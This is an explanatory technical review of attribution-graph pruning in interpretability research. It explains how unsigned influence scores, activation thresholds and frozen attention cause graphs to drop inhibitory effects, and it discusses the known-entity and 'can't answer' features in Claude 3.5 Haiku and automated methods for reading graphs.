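Edges can be positive or negative, and the edges into a feature add up to its input. A feature with edges of +4, +3 and −2 has an input of 5. If its threshold is 1, its activation is also 5. This sum is exact, unlike an attribution patching score. The approximations come from the transcoder and the parts held fixed.

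#### Cancellation inside an edge

Even before pruning, a single edge can hide opposing effects, because the weight from s to t is a sum over every linear path between them. One path runs directly along the residual stream, and others pass through one or more attention heads. Attention heads aren't nodes in these graphs, so their contributions appear only in the edge weights.

Suppose a model's input is "All's fair in love and", and a feature for "love" at the earlier position affects the logit of "love" through two heads. A copying head contributes +3.0, and a copy-suppression head contributes −2.6. The graph combines these into one edge of +0.4, which looks unimportant. Because attention is fixed, researchers could calculate each head's contribution separately, but the standard graph shows only the total.

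### The pruning algorithm

Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes first and then the edges:

1. Replace every edge with its absolute value.
2. Divide each edge by the sum of all edges into the same target, so that every node's inputs add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
3. Add up the influence along all paths, using B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
4. Score each node by its total influence on the logits, weighting each logit by its token's probability.
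5. Keep the highest-scoring nodes that together have 80% of the total score.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 4 on the smaller graph, then score each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's own score. For a logit, use the token's probability as the score.
7. Keep the highest-scoring edges that together have 98% of the total edge score.

In step 3, A covers paths of one edge, A² covers paths of two edges, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights. If a source supplies half of a feature's input, and that feature supplies 40% of a logit's input, the path adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the source's influence on the logit.

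Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read, and they call them arbitrary. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and edges by about 500. The 80% figure only roughly indicates how much of the effect on the output remains, because one path adds to the score of every node along it.

Implementations can differ at the cut-off. The pseudocode in *Circuit Tracing* stops before the total exceeds 80%, while *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same two thresholds, keeps the smallest number of top nodes that reaches 80%. The two rules differ by at most one node, which matters little in a graph with hundreds of nodes but does matter in small examples. The examples below use the second rule.

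#### What the score leaves out

An influence score doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the answer's logit. A feature that inhibits the answer lowers the logit, while a feature that inhibits this inhibitor raises it, because two negative effects multiply to a positive one. Both features get positive influence scores. The published graphs still mark edges as positive or negative, so a reader can work out the sign of a path's effect if all of its edges remain after pruning.

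Ignoring the signs also helps keep features with strong opposing effects in the graph. If the scores kept their signs, two such effects could cancel, and the feature could score near zero and be pruned, just as cancellation over paths can hide a component from attribution patching.

### Opposing effects from one source

Suppose a source feature S is the only input to two other features, P and Q. P contributes +10 to the logit of the answer and Q contributes −9. Another source, R, contributes +3 through a feature of its own.

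| Source | Contributions to the logit | Net effect | Unsigned influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | +10 and −9 | +1 | 86% |
| R | +3 | +3 | 14% |

R has three times the net effect of S but less than a sixth of S's influence. An 80% cut keeps S, P and Q but drops R and its feature, even though R supplies three quarters of the total of +4.

Whether this ranking is wrong depends on what the graph is used for. Removing S would lower the logit by only 1, so S is a poor choice for someone who wants to change the output. But S causes the two largest effects in the graph, and the signed edges from P and Q show that these effects nearly cancel.

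Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence from the original output. A feature's influence predicted this divergence better than its activation or its direct edge to the logit did. Features like S would weaken this relationship, so such close balance is probably not typical, though an average over many features can hide individual cases.

### One strong effect against many weak ones

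Suppose one feature contributes +10 to a logit and forty others contribute −0.2 each. The true total is 10 − 8 = 2. The absolute values sum to 18, of which the strong feature has 56% and each weak one has 1.1%. If these are the only nodes, pruning to 80% of that sum keeps the strong feature and 22 of the forty weak ones. The remaining contributions sum to 10 − 4.4 = 5.6, almost three times the true total.

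| Node threshold | Inhibitors kept, out of 40 | Total from the nodes kept (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 13 | 7.4 |
| 80% | 22 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 31 | 3.8 |
| 95% | 36 | 2.8 |

Pruning at 80% removes 45% of the inhibition and none of the support for the answer. The later edge cut removes at most one more inhibitor. If a single feature contributed −8 instead, it would rank second and stay in the graph, and the total would be correct.

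This pruning method is biased against weak effects, whatever their sign. If one inhibitor contributed −10 and sixty features contributed +0.2 each, the true total would be +2. Keeping 80% of the total absolute contribution would retain the inhibitor and 38 of the sixty positive features, for a total of −2.4. The pruned graph would then suggest that the features inhibit the token overall, when their net effect is to promote it.

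Pruning removes more inhibition than support only if inhibition is more spread out than support. Oskin found that the contributions against a predicted token are spread thinly over very many neurons and attention-head channels, which gives some reason to expect this. But transcoder features are different units and might combine many small contributions into a few larger ones.

#### Strong inhibitors in real graphs

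Single features with strong negative effects do appear in published work. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the same method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They often saw features in late layers that become active just before a particular token but lower its logit. For example, on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one such feature lowers the logit of the correct answer, "Austin". The researchers suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure what exact role the features play and why they are so common.

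Lindsey and colleagues applied an extra pruning step to the graphs they published and tagged some nodes of interest by hand so that this step would keep them. These graphs therefore can't show how often inhibitors survive ordinary pruning.

### Inhibition that never enters the graph

#### Features that are switched off

Only active features become nodes in the graph. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 0.5 and gets +6 from one source and −5 from another. Its input is +1, so it is active, and the graph includes the inhibitory edge of −5. If the inhibition is −8 instead, the input is −2 and the activation is 0. The graph then leaves out both the feature and the −8 edge, so it doesn't show inhibition that is strong enough to turn a feature off.

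The positive edges into any feature in the graph must outweigh the negative ones, because the feature would otherwise be inactive. So even before pruning, the graph includes inhibition only of features that stayed active.

Partial inhibition can also disappear. An edge's weight is proportional to the activation of its source, so if inhibition lowers a feature's activation from 6 to 1, every edge from that feature becomes one sixth as strong. Pruning is then more likely to remove the feature, along with the inhibitory edges into it.

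Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a feature's inactivity may be the key to a response and that their graphs don't explain it by default. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters, but much of the method's appeal is that it doesn't require a hypothesis in advance. Ameisen and colleagues suggest two ways to find candidates:

- Compare two similar prompts and look for features that are active on only one of them.
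- Remove active features one at a time and see which inactive features become active.

The public software library *circuit-tracer* has the same restriction, since it computes effects only for non-zero features. But it lets users test a suspected inhibitor by setting features to any value and observing the change in output.

#### Averages over many prompts

Combining many prompts doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Ameisen and colleagues also estimate connections that hold across prompts. The raw weight V_ij between features i and j is often misleading, because many pairs of features have large weights but are never active together. They therefore adjust each weight by how often and how strongly the two features are active at the same time:

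adjusted weight = V_ij × average(a_i × a_j) / average(a_j)

If feature i switches feature j off whenever i is active, then a_i × a_j is always 0, so the adjusted weight is also 0, however negative V_ij is. The adjustment therefore removes the most effective inhibition along with the misleading connections. Ameisen and colleagues note that the adjusted weights do not handle inhibition well.

#### Frozen attention

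Fixing the attention weights leaves out a different part of the explanation. A graph can include what an attention head copies from one position to another, but not why the head attends to the position it copies from.

In copy suppression, the head's negative contribution can appear as part of an edge from the earlier "love". But no edge connects the prediction of "love" to the head's attention, so the graph shows the features that trigger the suppression only as contributing positively to "love".

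Ameisen and colleagues give an example of the same limitation that doesn't involve suppression. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show how the second "Aunt" leads the model to attend to that earlier "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues found their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

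One proposed remedy is to score pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. Each pair would have a positive or negative effect on the attention score. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

### Known entities and the "can't answer" features

Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which inhibition is central to explaining Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers. The model answered "Basketball" when they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when they asked the same question about Michael Batkin, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a person.

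The graph for the first question contains a group of "can't answer" features, which are typically active when the Assistant says that it has too little information. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a human and the Assistant directly activate the "can't answer" features, so declining to answer seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further.

On the question about Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive or only weakly active, so a graph traced back from "Basketball" would show little or nothing about them. Lindsey and colleagues instead traced back from the "can't answer" features. They found that features related to Michael Jordan activate features for known entities and known answers, which in turn inhibit the "can't answer" features. They knew which missing features to look for from the comparison with Batkin.

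#### The intervention tests

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the activations of groups of features. They also asked the model to name a paper by each of two researchers. It said it could not confidently name one by Josh Batson, but it credited Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper he did not write.

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate known-entity and known-answer features | The model names a seemingly random sport |
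| Jordan's sport | Inhibit known-answer features | The model sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate unknown-name features | The model does not refuse |
| Paper by Batson | Activate known-answer features | The model makes up an answer |
| Paper by Karpathy | Strongly inhibit known-entity and known-answer features | The model eventually refuses |

The Karpathy case suggests how this mechanism can fail. Several known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognised the name. They inhibited the "can't answer" features even though the model had not learned the answer.

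The changes in the model's answers are the most useful evidence because they aren't guaranteed to agree with the graph. In these tests, the researchers set activations up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must agree with the graph.

Four of the five results fit the account, but activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

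Attention may account for some of the rest. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions in the activations of other models that represent known and unknown entities. Adding these directions could make a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about entities it didn't. It also disrupted later attention heads that normally carry facts about the entity to the final token. A graph with fixed attention can't include this effect.

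### How much inhibition does pruning remove?

Researchers usually judge a pruned graph by two scores. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from identified nodes rather than error terms, with more weight for influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the input tokens and passes through features, rather than starting at error terms. Nodes removed by pruning count as errors.

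For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.70 with 55 nodes at the 80% threshold, and 0.87 with 236 nodes at 95%. Neither score depends on the signs of the contributions, so losing inhibition lowers them just as losing an equal amount of support does.

Pruned contributions of opposite sign can also cancel before they affect the replacement score. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from several organisations, describes one way to calculate this score. The method adds each removed feature's output to the error term at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. If two features removed from the same layer and position contribute +2 and −2 to the same target, the error term's contribution to that target doesn't change, and the score doesn't reflect either loss. The 18 inhibitors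 removed in the earlier example all contribute negatively, so they would add −3.6 to the error terms and lower the score.

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for image-generating diffusion models and checks whether the attributions still add up to the total they are meant to explain. Pruning changes this sum because the removed nodes and edges had non-zero attributions. With the default settings, pruning reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of about 10, and it raises the average relative error by about 4 percentage points.

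This figure doesn't measure how much inhibition the graph lost. Removing contributions of +3 and −3 together leaves a signed sum unchanged, so the real losses could be much larger than 4 points. The pruning is also much milder than in *Circuit Tracing*, which typically reduces the number of edges by a factor of 500.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared one feature's influence on another with how much the second feature changed when the first was removed. The rank correlation was 0.72 over 20 prompts. But they took the absolute value of each change because influence has no sign, so the result doesn't show whether the graph keeps inhibition as well as it keeps support.

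No published measurement of pruning loss seems to separate positive from negative edges. Researchers could do this with a simple calculation, adding up the positive and negative inputs separately for each node in the pruned graph, before and after pruning. In the example with forty weak inhibitors, they would find that the graph kept 100% of the support and 55% of the inhibition. The calculation would not count features that were already inactive.

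Attribution graphs explain why a model behaved as it did on a prompt, but not why it didn't behave differently. The review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues lists this broader problem as an open question, and researchers still need a way to identify the suppressive edges that mattered.

### Other ways to prune

Most later work uses the same basic approach but varies the details. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) still keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the final logit, but lowers the edge threshold to 95%.

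*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes every edge whose absolute value is below a small fixed cut-off, so edges of the same size are either all kept or all removed. In the example with forty inhibitors of −0.2, a cut-off of 0.1 would keep all of them and give the true total of 2, while a cut-off of 0.3 would remove them all and give 10.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses attribution graphs to trace how a concept injected into a model affects whether the model detects it. It measures the strength of each edge by its absolute weight, so an inhibitory connection counts as much as an equally strong supporting one.

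#### Ignoring negative edges

Ameisen and colleagues mention that the first step of their algorithm could set negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. In the forty-inhibitor example, the supporting feature would then have all the influence, so pruning would remove every inhibitor and the total would be 10.

An inhibitor could remain in the graph if it also supported something else that mattered. But a path containing any inhibitory edge would have no influence, even if two inhibitory effects along it combined to support the answer. This option is suitable for showing what supports an answer, but not for explaining why the answer isn't stronger.

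#### Separate limits

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) prunes the edges between each pair of layers separately, so that layers with large values don't crowd out those with small ones. The pruning can use either a global threshold or a cumulative share for each layer.

Researchers could likewise prune positive and negative edges separately, keeping the smallest set of positive edges with 80% of the total support and doing the same for the negative edges. In the forty-inhibitor example, this would keep the strong feature and 32 inhibitors. Their total would be 3.6, which is closer to the true total of 2 than the 5.6 from a single ranking, but the graph would be larger, with 33 features instead of 23.

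#### Signed influence

*SCAN* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to edit a model's knowledge, sums attributions over all direct and indirect paths and then applies a cumulative threshold. Such a sum can use signed or unsigned entries. If they are signed, the total is a net effect, so S in the earlier example would rank below R because its contributions of +10 and −9 nearly cancel.

Calculating both versions would separate the two directions. If the signed and unsigned matrices use the same divisors, then

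supporting influence = (unsigned influence + signed influence) / 2

inhibiting influence = (unsigned influence − signed influence) / 2

S has an unsigned influence of 86.4% and a signed influence of 4.5%, so 45.5% supports the answer and 40.9% opposes it. Reporting both figures would show that S has strong effects in both directions. This takes only one more matrix calculation, but it can't recover inactive features or effects that cancel within a single edge.

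### Automated reading of pruned graphs

Even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and an experienced researcher may need an hour or two to read it. Several groups have therefore tried to automate part of the work. An automated method that uses only the pruned graph can't take into account inhibition that pruning removed.

#### Labelling features by when they are active

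Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group the features of a graph automatically. They start with a graph that has already been through one round of pruning and keep the nodes with 95% of the cumulative influence. Then they run each remaining feature on four or five related prompts, record where it is most active, and assign it one of four roles:

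| Role | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Dictionary | Active on one particular word, such as "Texas" |
| Concept | Active on a small family of related words |
| Relationship | Active across much of the prompt |
| Say X | Active on words such as "is" or "the" near a particular content word |

None of these roles is for features that suppress an answer. The rules use a feature's layer and when it is active, but not whether it raises or lowers the answer's logit. This could be a problem for the late features Lindsey and colleagues found that become active just before a token but lower its logit. A feature that suppresses "Austin" could easily be labeled "Say (Austin)" and grouped with features that promote it.

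Ameisen and colleagues advise grouping features only if their effects on later nodes have the same sign. Checking the sign of each feature's edge to the answer would catch many groups that mix opposite effects, but only if pruning had kept those edges.

The groups are still useful overall, despite any mislabelled suppressors. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Birardi and Paulo's method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups. To test the groups, they weakened the features for another state and strengthened those for Texas. This changed the answer to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states, compared with 38 for groups labelled by people and none for random features.

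Choosing features by influence alone succeeded for only 6 of the 49 states. These features may have been too general, or some may have inhibited the new answer, in which case strengthening them would have been counterproductive. Birardi and Paulo did not distinguish between these explanations.

In three of the four subject areas tested, changing random features as a control lowered the original answer's logit more than changing the labelled features did. A fall in an answer's logit is therefore weak evidence that an intervention has activated a dedicated inhibitor, unless researchers compare it with the effect of a similar change to random features.

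Birardi and Paulo let attention change during these tests, although it was fixed in the graphs. They think this difference may explain some of the failures.

#### Judging reasoning from graph statistics

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains a classifier to detect errors in a model's reasoning steps without labeling individual features. The classifier uses statistics of the pruned graph, such as the number of nodes, their influence and activation, and the sum, mean and standard deviation of the edge weights.

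Summing or averaging signed edge weights can also cause cancellation. A graph with edges of +5 and −5 has the same sum and mean as one with edges of +1 and −1. The standard deviation would distinguish them, but separate totals for positive and negative edges would show more directly how much inhibition the graph contains.

A classifier could learn to recognise errors from indirect signs even when the relevant inhibitor is missing. In the Karpathy example, the "can't answer" features should have been active but were not, and their absence might have changed the rest of the graph in a recognisable way. But a successful classification wouldn't show which features were missing or what had suppressed them.

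Language models could also read the graphs directly. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues ask in their review how well models do this and how much prompts and tools could improve their performance. For inhibition, a fair test would include cases like the question about Michael Jordan, in which the graph traced from the answer leaves out the features that matter. The model reading the graph would then have to propose a second prompt for comparison, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Michael Batkin, instead of only describing the nodes it was given.
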